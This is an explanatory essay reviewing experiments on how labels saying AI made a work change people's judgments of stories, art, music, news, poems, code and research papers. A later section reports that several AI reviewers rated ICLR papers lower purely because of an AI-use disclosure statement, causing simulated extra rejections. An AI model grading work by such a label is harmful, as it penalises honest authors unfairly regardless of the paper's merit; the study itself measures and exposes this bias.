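Readers also disagreed in ways the average does not show. People who felt negative about AI were less willing to recommend the story when Claude was the named author, but this difference disappeared among those most positive about AI. The results of an earlier experiment, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), are compatible with this. Disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of essays and stories, especially if AI had supplied new content, and often made the ratings more varied.

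Some of the readers who dislike AI may be biased, but refusing to recommend Claude's story could also be a protest, like the festival jurors' pledge, rather than a judgment of its quality.

### Effort and authenticity

The labels strongly affected how much work readers thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes when no author was named, and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Readers who thought the story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, including among those who knew Claude wrote it.

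Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, which means treating the effort behind a work as a sign of its quality. It's often sensible. Someone choosing between two wedding cakes without tasting them might reasonably pick the one that took three days to make. But the rule is less useful to people who can judge the work directly, as Todasco and Cesare's readers could after reading the whole story.

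Their data don't show that effort caused the enjoyment. Readers may assume a story took a long time because they like it. If perceived effort mattered a great deal, cutting it from two and a half hours to six minutes should have lowered enjoyment a lot, but average enjoyment was only about 0.2 points lower. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the stated effort directly, for example by telling some readers that a person had spent a week revising Claude's draft.

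Raj and colleagues found that the best explanation for the lower ratings was that readers thought writing made by AI, or with its help, was less authentic. But "authentic" may partly mean "made by a person", in which case the explanation comes close to saying that people prefer human writing because it is human.

Still, Dutton's view of art as an achievement would predict a preference like this. It also suggests the label should matter more when readers rate how impressive a story is than when they rate how clear its sentences are.

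### Which judgements of a picture change

Research on pictures allows a rough test of this, because psychologists have asked about many different qualities. In 2023, when public image generators were about a year old, *Defending humankind* reported four experiments in which 1,708 people found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, a study from the same period, found that people valued art made jointly by a person and an AI program less than human art but more than art by AI alone. In later studies of fiction, by contrast, AI help lowered ratings about as much as AI authorship.

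De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the results of many studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, says that the studies appeared between January 2017 and September 2024 and supplied 191 separate measurements. De Rooij sorted the measurements into three kinds and got a different pooled effect for each:

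- There was a small negative effect on how people saw basic features such as colour and shape.
- Feelings and preferences, such as beauty, awe and liking, also showed a small negative effect.
- For meaning and interpretation, including how profound, creative or skilful the work seemed, the negative effect was moderate.

Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and moderate if it is about half. The standard deviation measures how much people's ratings normally differ from the average. Even with a moderate effect, many people told that AI made the picture would rate it higher than the average person who believes a human made it.

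The moderate effect is also the easiest to defend, because the label is evidence about how much skill a picture took. A viewer who lowers her estimate of that skill may be correcting a false belief.

Nobody can say the same about colour, because a red is just as bright whoever chose it. Someone who finds it duller under an AI label is mistaken. The effect on colour ratings is therefore the clearest evidence in the meta-analysis that labels distort how people perceive a work, or at least how they report perceiving it. But the effect is small and comes from only six studies.

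The results varied widely between studies, more than chance would explain. The bias was much weaker among younger people than older ones, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

He also doubts how well some of the experiments apply to real life. Many presented AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as one material among others. Telling people that a machine has replaced the artist may provoke a reaction that an ordinary gallery label wouldn't.

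### News and political messages

Readers of news mostly want to know whether an article is true, and they usually can't check. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. They used a random sample of the population, while most researchers in this field use volunteers from the internet. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen). For about half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

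The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. This change is small, but with so many people it is very unlikely to be chance. The notice also made readers slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on whether they supported it.

*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans, who read messages about public policies labelled as the work of either AI or a human expert. The messages moved their opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no difference, even though most people believed the label. So people may say they trust AI-written text less but still be persuaded by it just as much.

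The drop in perceived accuracy may not be prejudice, since chatbots in 2024 often made things up and a reader who knew this had some reason to be more cautious. But most of the sample had heard little about generative AI, so they may not have known this. Wang and colleagues gave half of their respondents a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected this to increase the penalty, but it reduced it by 0.16 points. They suggest that some of the distrust came from unfamiliarity. It would be odd for a reminder of what chatbots are to reassure people who were relying on what they knew of chatbots' mistakes.

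### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

When people rate a human-labelled work above an AI-labelled one, they may be marking the AI work down or the human work up. To tell which, researchers need a third group with no label. If the unlabelled work scores as high as the human-labelled work, the AI label lowers ratings, and if it scores as low as the AI-labelled work, the human label raises them. The test with Queneau's passages can't separate the two effects, because every labelled pair had one passage labelled human and one labelled AI.

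Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used two AI tools, Suno and Stable Audio, to make 76 instrumental pieces in styles from swing to doom metal. They split 178 listeners into three groups and had each person rate 18 pieces. One group believed that AI had composed everything. Another believed that the pieces came from film soundtracks, which implied a human composer. The third was told that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and had to guess which.

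On a five-point scale of liking, the pieces averaged 3.18 when labelled as soundtracks, 2.88 when labelled as AI music and 2.87 with no stated composer. Compared with stating no composer, the human label raised ratings by about 0.3 points and the AI label did not lower them. The story with no named author also scored lowest in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, at 4.37, although none of the differences there was reliable.

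If this pattern holds, these listeners treated AI music like music of unknown origin and gave extra credit to music they thought a person had written. "Hostility to AI" would therefore be a poor description of what they felt.

But neither comparison group was ideal. Stammer and colleagues point out that people tend to think well of film music, so the word "soundtrack" may have raised ratings in a way that "written by a human" would not. The listeners without a stated composer had just been told that some of the pieces were by AI and had to keep wondering which ones, so they may have partly applied the AI label themselves.

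The researchers think that differences between listeners mattered more than the label. People with a better opinion of AI liked the music more, whichever group they were in. Once the researchers took account of this and of personality, the advantage of the soundtrack label shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. However, the plausible range still ran from about zero to 0.43, so the advantage may well be real. The researchers asked about attitudes to AI only after people had listened to the music, when the labels could already have influenced their answers.

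Both of these effects were smaller than the difference in quality that listeners heard between the two AI tools. They rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels.

Earlier experiments on music had produced conflicting results. Stammer and colleagues cite tests with string quartets and pop songs that found no bias against AI. In another experiment, by Daniel Shank and colleagues, the AI label lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but not for electronic music, which already sounded to them like something a machine might make. Stammer's group looked for a difference between genres and found none.

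The drop in the British news experiment is harder to describe as a bonus for humans, because the experiment compared an AI label with no label. One explanation is that people's assumptions about unlabelled work vary. Someone reading what looks like a BBC article probably assumes a journalist wrote it, so she withdraws credit she had already given when she sees the notice about ChatGPT. Stammer's listeners had made no such assumption. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that label experiments, by design, don't show what people believe when there is no label.

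If that explanation is right, the penalty for an AI label and the bonus for a human label may be the same preference measured from different starting points. As more people suspect that any unlabelled picture or song is AI-made, the AI label should lower ratings less and the human label should raise them more, even if nobody's opinion of AI changes.

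## What people assume when nobody says who made the work

Most pictures, songs and articles reach people without a reliable note on who made them. Unlike participants in a label experiment, these people have to guess, and they may base the guess on how much they like the work. Someone who loves a painting may conclude that a person must have painted it. So if people prefer the works they believe humans made, the belief may be either a cause or a result of the preference.

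People often don't consider that AI might have made the work. In an experiment reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared passages of moral reasoning, half of them written by a computer. Only seven participants (2.5%) guessed without prompting that some of the passages weren't by humans. Most thought undergraduates had written them all.

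### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, showed his readers 50 pictures and asked which ones a human had made. Human artists, including Gauguin and Basquiat, had made 24, and AI image generators had made 26. Alexander explains in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* that he excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoided the generators' familiar style, which made the test harder than spotting AI pictures in everyday life. About 11,000 people took it, and the median score was 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

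Many people went by style, tending to assume that 19th-century paintings were human and digital art was AI, although Alexander had warned them not to. They made mistakes in both directions. Of the respondents, 84% thought an AI-made Paris scene was human, and the same percentage thought a picture of a giant ship by the digital artist Mitchell Stuart was AI-made. About 60% thought AI had made an 1827 painting by Ingres, in which a Greek temple bears lettering that looks like gibberish in English.

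In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed all 542,208 answers, concentrating on the 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and also guessed who made it. These people judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to people in general. For example, 66% of the people whose favourite was an AI-made picture of rooftops thought a human had made it, compared with 28% of everyone else.

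The gap ran in the same direction for all 50 pictures. It was about as large for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so it can't come only from people recognising real human art. It was also no smaller among people who had never seen any of the pictures. People who said they mainly looked for technical errors, such as extra fingers, showed nearly as large a gap (23.4 points) as those who openly treated good or creative art as human (23.8).

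### The favourites of people who dislike AI art

Alexander also asked people to rate AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The table shows what each group chose. The middle column covers only people whose favourite was AI-made, and the last column is a share of the whole group.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Believed their AI-made favourite was human | Had an AI-made favourite and believed it human |
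|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

In every group, between a third and two fifths of people loved an AI picture that they thought a human had made. People who disliked AI art chose AI pictures less often, but when they did, they were more likely to credit the picture to a human. This was partly because the AI pictures they chose also fooled other people. But even for the same picture, they were 8.9 percentage points more likely than the most positive group to make this mistake.

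The most negative group identified 63.9% of all the pictures correctly, slightly more than the most positive group's 60.3%. But they recognised only 20% of their own AI-made favourites as AI, compared with 44% in the most positive group.

Among people who loathed AI art, that dislike seems to have had little effect on which pictures they chose when they didn't know which were AI-made. 53% of them chose a human-made picture, although slightly more than half of the pictures on offer were AI-made. Alexander concluded that they "still preferred AI paintings to humans", but he based this on the group's most popular choices. Their top two favourites and half of their top ten were AI-made.

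Choosing an AI picture doesn't make these people hypocrites. As Alexander says, they may be tired of the bad AI art they usually see, which he deliberately left out of the test. Some of them also notice faults that other people miss. His friend Ilzo, a digital artist, disliked an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he particularly admired. She pointed out ornaments that didn't represent anything and arches that trailed off halfway. Professional artists who hated AI art scored 68% on the test.

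The test also left out much of what people value in art. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz cites Max Read's objection that the test measured reactions to image files without any context.

### Poems that people rated before guessing

Alexander asked for favourites at the end, so people could have chosen among pictures they had already decided were made by humans. To check this, Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that Porter and Machery (2024) had reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In one part, 230 people read ten poems, five by poets such as Chaucer and T. S. Eliot and five by ChatGPT. They rated each poem from 1 to 7 and only then guessed who had written it.

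Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to attribute a poem to a human for each extra point they gave it. The increase was almost the same for human and AI poems. This tendency made their guesses worse because they liked the AI poems more, rating them 5.30 on average, compared with 4.18 for the human poems. They thought humans had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems.

Porter and Machery had found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with 1,634 people, who guessed whether each poem was by a human or AI but didn't rate the poems. The five poems readers least often credited to a human were all by human poets. In 144 explanations of their guesses, readers complained that a human poem didn't make sense, compared with 29 for AI poems. Porter and Machery think readers found the AI poems easier to follow, preferred them for that reason, and mistook the difficulty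 of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

Most of these readers rarely read poetry, so their ratings are weak evidence about which poems are better. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the study with an essay titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may well be right about the poems, but that wouldn't undermine the finding about authorship, which only requires that readers credited humans with the poems they liked.

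### Why liking and belief go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations:

- People enjoy a work more because they believe a human made it.
- People treat their enjoyment as evidence, reasoning that a work which moves them must have a human mind behind it.
- Some other impression, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, makes people both like the work and think it human.
- People want their answers to be consistent, so having praised a work, they say a human made it.

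Some evidence suggests that people enjoy a work more when they believe a human made it. Readers who thought a human had written a poem rated it 0.89 points higher. Porter and Machery raised ratings by a similar amount, 0.81 points, when they told other readers that a named poet had written it. The link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it was also strongest among people who disliked AI art, at 24.8 points. They presumably have the most to gain from believing that a human made their favourite.

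But the link was still 16.6 points among people with the highest opinion of AI art. If they don't care who made a picture, they may be treating their enjoyment as evidence that a human made it. Some people said they reasoned this way. When people explained a guess by mentioning qualities such as beauty or creativity, they had guessed "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems. However, few explanations mentioned such qualities, and people who admire AI art may still care whether a human made the work.

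The data rule out one version of the third explanation, that people like famous human works and also recognise them. They can't rule out a sense of intention, which an AI picture can also give, or a wish to be consistent. In an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, 65 people rated images and guessed their origin, doing the two tasks in random order. The order made no difference, but a wish to be consistent could affect answers in either order.

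Chen and colleagues suggest separating the first two explanations with a method from research on mood. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, unless someone points out what has caused the mood. Researchers could show people pictures while pleasant music plays, then tell some of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. The warning should make people rely less on their enjoyment if they use it as evidence of a human artist, but should change little if believing the artist is human causes the enjoyment.

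Someone who enjoys a picture less because she suspects that AI made it is applying a double standard, and can fairly be called biased. If she dislikes the picture first and then concludes that AI made it, she has judged it on its merits, though she may be wrong about who made it.

### How a low opinion of AI work could confirm itself

If people credit humans with the work they like and blame AI for the work they don't, their experience will seem to show that AI work is bad, however good it is. For example, someone might see 100 unlabelled pictures, 50 by humans and 50 by AI, with half of each group good. Suppose she attributes 70% of the good pictures to humans and 70% of the bad ones to AI, whatever their real source. She will then believe she has seen 50 human pictures, 35 of them good, and 50 AI pictures, 15 of them good. Although she judged the quality of every picture fairly, she will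 conclude that humans are more than twice as likely to make a good one.

If most of the pictures a viewer has seen labelled as AI were bad, she can reasonably suspect that a good unlabelled picture was made by a human. But it would be circular to count that picture later as further evidence that good pictures come from humans, because she classified it as human only by assuming that they do.

When nobody says who made a piece of work, people judge from its quality whether AI made it, so even flawless AI work may do nothing for AI's reputation. The complaints about AI code were different, because reviewers there noticed careless AI work from signs such as emojis. People can judge work this way even when nobody's job is at stake.

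The experiments support the first step: people guess whether a person or AI made unlabelled work partly by how much they like it. The poetry ratings show this for disliked work as well as favourites. No one has shown the next step, that these guesses lower people's opinion of AI. Alexander questioned people only once, as did Porter and Machery. Alexander also asked for opinions of AI art after showing the pictures, so the pictures could have affected the answers. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether opinions shape people's guesses or the reverse.

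The effect could be weak, because people may forget their guesses or not take them seriously. They also see AI work with honest labels, and sometimes they learn that AI helped make something they loved, as players of *Clair Obscur* did. To measure the effect, researchers could follow people for several months, tell a random half of them who really made the work they had liked and disliked, and see whether the two groups' opinions of AI diverged.

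### Suspicion in book reviews

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. An AI model identified 38 reviews (4.4%) in which the reviewer seemed to suspect AI authorship, although two of these did not mention AI. Suspicion was most common in reviews of books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 (35.1%). No other category exceeded 6%.

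Two reviewers blamed AI for books older than ChatGPT. One wrote in 2024 about a book from 2018, and the other wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 "read like copied from ChatGPT". The second reviewer may have meant this more as an insult than an accusation. Dibia thinks some reviewers now use "AI-generated" as a general term for formulaic prose.

A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those reviewing books on AI and machine learning suspected AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those reviewing history, gardening and self-help books. Readers may be more likely to think of AI authorship when the book is about AI. These books may also contain more AI writing, in which case readers are right to suspect them more. Dibia can't tell how much each contributes, because nobody knows which of the books AI helped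 to write.

Some of the suspicion had better grounds, such as when several reviewers of the same book pointed to an author who didn't seem to exist or to AI-generated pictures in a colouring book. But seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence. Others cited poor grammar, whereas in research that Dibia cites, people who often use chatbots treated perfect grammar as the sign of AI.

Because Dibia looked for suspicion only in critical reviews, the study can't show whether readers who loved a book assumed that a person wrote it. It does show that a book could draw suspicion and still sell well. Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, and the most heavily accused book had a rating of 4.1 stars.

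### When the accused is human

In October 2026, viewers of Olivia Rodrigo's music video "Expectations" decided that a brief cartoon sequence was AI-generated. Creative Bloq's *Olivia Rodrigo just showed creatives how to deal with false design allegations* reports that her official fan account replied with behind-the-scenes footage of the hand-drawn characters, the 2D and 3D animation, and the analogue television screens used to make it. The musician Benn Jordan writes in *Not Everything is AI Art* that every video on his YouTube channel in the last couple of years has drawn comments shaming him for using AI artwork.

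People can easily mistake human writing for AI writing. In a small study, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters recognised only 5 of 30 human texts as purely human. They thought AI had written 13 and had helped with the other 12.

Many accusations are harder to settle than the one against Rodrigo. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove that she wrote her novel *Wild Horse Country*, which her agent reportedly dropped.

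*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of public trial that some Chinese artists who draw characters to order now face. An accuser challenges the artist to draw a new picture on a livestream, often with money at stake, and members of the community then vote on whether AI made the disputed one. The researchers interviewed 17 participants, and the accuser had won every completed contest on their list. Some of those artists probably did use AI, but the researchers interviewed far more accusers than accused, and they warn that they may have missed artists who cleared their names. The vote isn't proof either, because an artist who used AI for the disputed picture may still draw well on camera, and nerves may make an honest artist draw badly.

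## Whether professionals and scientists mark down disclosed AI use

Programmers and scientists increasingly have to say whether they used AI, whereas people who accuse an artist of using it usually have to guess. A growing number of code-review tools show a note about AI near the author's name. From 2027, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. The people who read these disclosures often have more expertise than the participants in most label experiments, and their verdicts can affect someone's career. Many experiments show that people think less of a worker who admits to using AI, but there is much less evidence that they think less of the work.

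### Trust in people who admit using AI

The widest evidence is in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports thirteen preregistered experiments. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. They judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and in every experiment they had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded differently, when people knew about the AI beforehand, and when disclosure was compulsory. It falls even further if someone else exposes hidden AI use, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

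Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job. This is closer to an objection on principle than a complaint about quality. For example, a student can trust a professor less for marking essays with AI and still agree with the mark.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Employees expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people also judged AI users more harshly than employees who got help from a colleague or from other software, so the penalty isn't just for needing help. The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes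 a hiring task in which participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

Patients seem to react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. Compared with doctors who said they never used AI, those who said they did seemed less warm and less competent, and participants were less willing to book an appointment with them. Some of that gap could come from participants favoring doctors who promised never to use AI, since few real doctors advertise such a promise.

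### Identical code at a Chinese technology company

Unlike those results, *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) shows how experts judge finished work. In the study, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same short piece of Python code. Some believed another engineer had written it with AI, and the rest believed the engineer had written it without AI. Reviewers rated the engineer 9% less competent if they thought AI had helped.

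Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that reviewers rated engineers' competence at 6.80 on average without AI and 6.18 with it, while their ratings of the code's quality did not change significantly. Lowering the competence rating could be reasonable, because it takes less skill to produce a piece of code with help than without it.

The way reviewers distributed the penalty is harder to defend. Acar and colleagues found that reviewers penalized women and older workers more. If reviewers had only been subtracting the AI's contribution, they would have marked every engineer down by the same amount.

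The penalty also depended on whether the reviewer had adopted AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that reviewers at the Chinese company who had not adopted AI lowered their competence ratings by 0.46 standard deviations, while those who had adopted it lowered theirs by only 0.02. Only 41% of the engineers there had adopted AI, although the company had installed an AI coding assistant on everyone's computer.

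### No detected penalty at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues then tested whether the penalty would appear in a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three came from earlier research and contained deliberate bugs. The fourth was a tic-tac-toe program written by AI, with no planted bugs.

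Each piece of code carried the name of a fictional engineer at either the most junior grade or the much higher grade of Principal. The note describing the code ended with a statement that AI had assisted with it or that the engineer had used no AI. The researchers assigned names, grades and AI statements to the code at random, so a difference in ratings could not come from the code itself.

The AI note had no detectable effect on any rating of the code or its author. Competence ratings were slightly lower with the note (d = -0.07, a difference in standard deviations), but a gap that small could easily be chance. On the scale used in the main analysis, the true effect plausibly lay between -0.13 and +0.06, while the penalty at the Chinese company would have been about -0.28.

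The same reviewers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. They also thought the junior engineer was less skilful and more likely to give up easily. The author's rank didn't affect how many comments the reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

The AI label was less prominent than the author's rank, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers read the labels and didn't mind AI. The rank stayed at the top of the page, beside a name and photograph, while the AI label was one sentence in the description. After each piece of code, reviewers first stated the author's level and then rated the code. They were never asked whether the author had used AI.

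The biggest weakness is that nobody checked whether participants had noticed the AI note. Butler and colleagues searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI and found them in 28 of 238 comments on code with an AI note, compared with 7 of 236 on code without one. So some reviewers noticed, but there is no way to tell how many.

The experiment rules out a penalty as heavy as the one the Chinese engineers gave only if roughly half of the reviewers or more noticed the note. If those who noticed it penalized AI that heavily and the others didn't react, the average penalty would have been smaller than 0.13, which the results allow, whenever fewer than about 46% noticed.

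The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance, and all the participants came from one company. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and four of the seven researchers work there. An engineer at a company that sells these tools might hesitate to mark a colleague down for using them, even in a study.

### Does familiarity with AI remove the penalty?

Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 81.2% used it to review code. Butler and colleagues think this is why they found no penalty. The lenient adopters at the Chinese company fit that explanation. So do the results of the hiring task, where participants held AI use against candidates only if the participants didn't use AI themselves.

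But the engineers chose whether to use the assistant, so those who did may have thought well of AI beforehand rather than been won over by using it. They also had a reason to be lenient, since an engineer who uses AI every day and marks a colleague down for it is implicitly marking herself down. Both the adopters' leniency and the non-adopters' harshness could be self-serving.

Other results don't fit as well. Butler and colleagues report that Schilke and Reimann found that people favourable to technology penalized AI use less, but still penalized it. In the experiment with doctors' advertisements, younger participants reacted more strongly than older ones, even though younger people probably use AI more.

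The British news experiment offers some causal evidence, because Wang and colleagues chose at random who would read an explanation of generative AI, and the explanation reduced the penalty. But reading a paragraph about AI is very different from working with it for a year. A company could test familiarity properly by giving an AI assistant to a random half of its engineers and having all of them review labelled code some months later.

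### AI-use statements in research papers

AI systems now do some of the reviewing of research papers, so an author's statement about AI may reach an AI reader. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, detected substantial AI-written text in about 27% of the reviews at ICLR's 2025 conference. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section on AI use. They read the statements in 160 submissions and wrote versions that closely followed real ones:

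- **Writing:** AI only checked the grammar and polished the text.
- **Code:** AI wrote experimental code and edited the manuscript, but the ideas and experimental design were the authors' own.
- **Research help:** AI also commented on the methods and helped to analyse and interpret the results.
- **Research agent:** AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step.

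They added two statements that had no real counterpart in their sample. One was that the authors had used no AI, and the other was that AI had done everything, from developing the ideas to writing the text. Six AI systems then produced 23,652 reviews using a form based on the conference's own. Five of the systems were language models, and the sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

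The table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed from the average under the "no AI" statement. The systems gave these ratings without writing a review first.

| AI reviewer | Writing | Research agent | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | -0.01 | -0.11 | -2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | -0.13 | -0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | -0.05 | -0.19 | -0.37 |
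| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | -0.14 | -4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -0.03 | -0.09 | -0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | -0.06 | -0.48 | -0.52 |

No reviewer significantly lowered its ratings for AI help with writing, code or research. Jev, Sonnet and Argon rated papers lower for using the research agent, but the other three reviewers' drops could be due to chance. Jev's drop is smaller than Flash's but more reliable, because Jev usually gives the same paper the same rating twice. Every reviewer gave lower ratings when AI had supposedly done everything.

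Flash's drop of 4.12 points shrank to 0.51 when Flash had to write a review before giving a rating. Perhaps it relied heavily on the statement until it had to discuss the paper's contents. Writing a review first made much less difference for the other language models.

Each statement had only one main wording, so the reviewers may have reacted to the phrasing rather than to how much the AI did. The language models also used little reasoning, and none came from OpenAI. Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude helped design their experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that they reviewed every step. Their disclosure is similar to the "research agent" statement, for which half of the reviewers marked papers down.

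### How a small drop becomes a rejection

The drop of 0.19 points out of 10 is small on average but larger for the papers it affects. The form allows only six ratings, two points apart, so most papers keep their rating and a few lose two points. Sonnet lowered its average rating for 20 of the 150 papers and raised it for 2.

A conference with limited space accepts papers by rank. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026, so a paper just above the cut-off that loses one step can fall behind papers that had ranked below it. A strong paper would usually still be accepted after the loss, and a weak one would have been rejected anyway.

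Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer makes every decision. They gave each accepted paper in turn the "research agent" statement and left all the others with "no AI". All six AI reviewers sometimes rated an unchanged paper differently the second time, so the researchers counted only the rejections beyond those that a second "no AI" review would cause. Out of every 100 accepted papers, the statement led to about 18 extra rejections when Sonnet was the reviewer, 16 with Argon and 13 with Jev.

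The average drop in ratings is a poor guide to the number of extra rejections. Jev's probabilities also give an expected rating, which can be a fraction such as 7.3. The "research agent" statement lowered this expected rating by 0.44 points on average, about as much as Argon's 0.48-point drop, but led to 77 extra rejections per 100 accepted papers, compared with 16 for Argon. Argon lowered its ratings of 44 papers and left most of the others unchanged. Jev's expected rating fell for 144 of the 150 papers, and many accepted papers had been only slightly above the cut-off. No real review form accepts such fractional ratings, but a conference that ranked papers by an AI system's probabilities would get this result.

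Real conferences use several reviewers and a chair who makes the recommendation, so one reviewer's bias would probably count for less. The simulation also assumes that only one author discloses AI use. If every paper carried the same statement and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. In practice, 24 of the 160 submissions the researchers read reported that AI did research work largely on its own.

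Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently judged the same 882 papers. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An author whose paper is rejected after an honest statement about AI use usually can't know whether the statement contributed to the rejection.

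### What is known about human reviewers

In November 2026, Leysen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no study had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. Their own results can't settle this. AI judges may be a poor substitute for people, since labels swayed them about two and a half times as much as human readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment with passages by Queneau and GPT-4.

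The closest experiment with people used only abstracts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise, all of whom had used language models. Participants read abstracts written by the papers' authors, versions edited by an AI model, and versions the model wrote from the full paper. Half knew which was which, and the others had to guess.

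Knowing the source raised trust in the human abstracts from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from -2 to 2, and trust in the AI-edited ones from 0.28 to 0.83. Trust in the AI-written ones barely rose, from 0.51 to 0.54, so they went from the most trusted version to the least. With so few participants, that reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, disclosure put fully AI-written abstracts at a disadvantage without lowering their score.

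These experts didn't object to AI in general, though. Those who knew the sources picked the AI-edited version 55% of the time when choosing among three versions of the same abstract. Participants who had to guess the sources showed no clear preference. They had been looking for signs of AI and suspected it in every kind of abstract, which may be why they trusted all the abstracts less. Like the listeners who had to guess in Stammer's music experiment, they aren't a good substitute for readers who haven't thought about AI.

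Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested how reviewers judge abstracts that carry no AI label. They paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts, some written by the original authors and some by GPT-4o. Then 159 reviewers, who didn't know the source, decided whether each edited abstract adequately represented the research. When the editors hadn't known the source either, reviewers accepted 73.0% of the abstracts that began as human work and 70.6% of those that began as AI work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

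The acceptance rate for AI drafts rose to 77.3% when the editors knew that AI had written them. The editors may have revised those drafts differently, but the increase could also be chance. Since the reviewers never saw a disclosure, the experiment can't measure a penalty for one. It does suggest that if human reviewers mark down an edited AI draft whose origin is disclosed, the prose may not be the reason.

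Sharma and colleagues studied real decisions, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They identified AI help from word frequencies, so they measured AI use that software could detect rather than use that authors disclosed. At ICLR, human reviewers gave papers with detected AI text an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for the others.

To separate AI use from quality, one study used one human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the remaining ratings. Among weak papers, human reviewers rated those with AI text about one point lower than those without. Among strong papers, there was almost no difference. Reviewers who disliked AI on principle would have marked down the strong papers with AI text too, unless that text was harder to spot.

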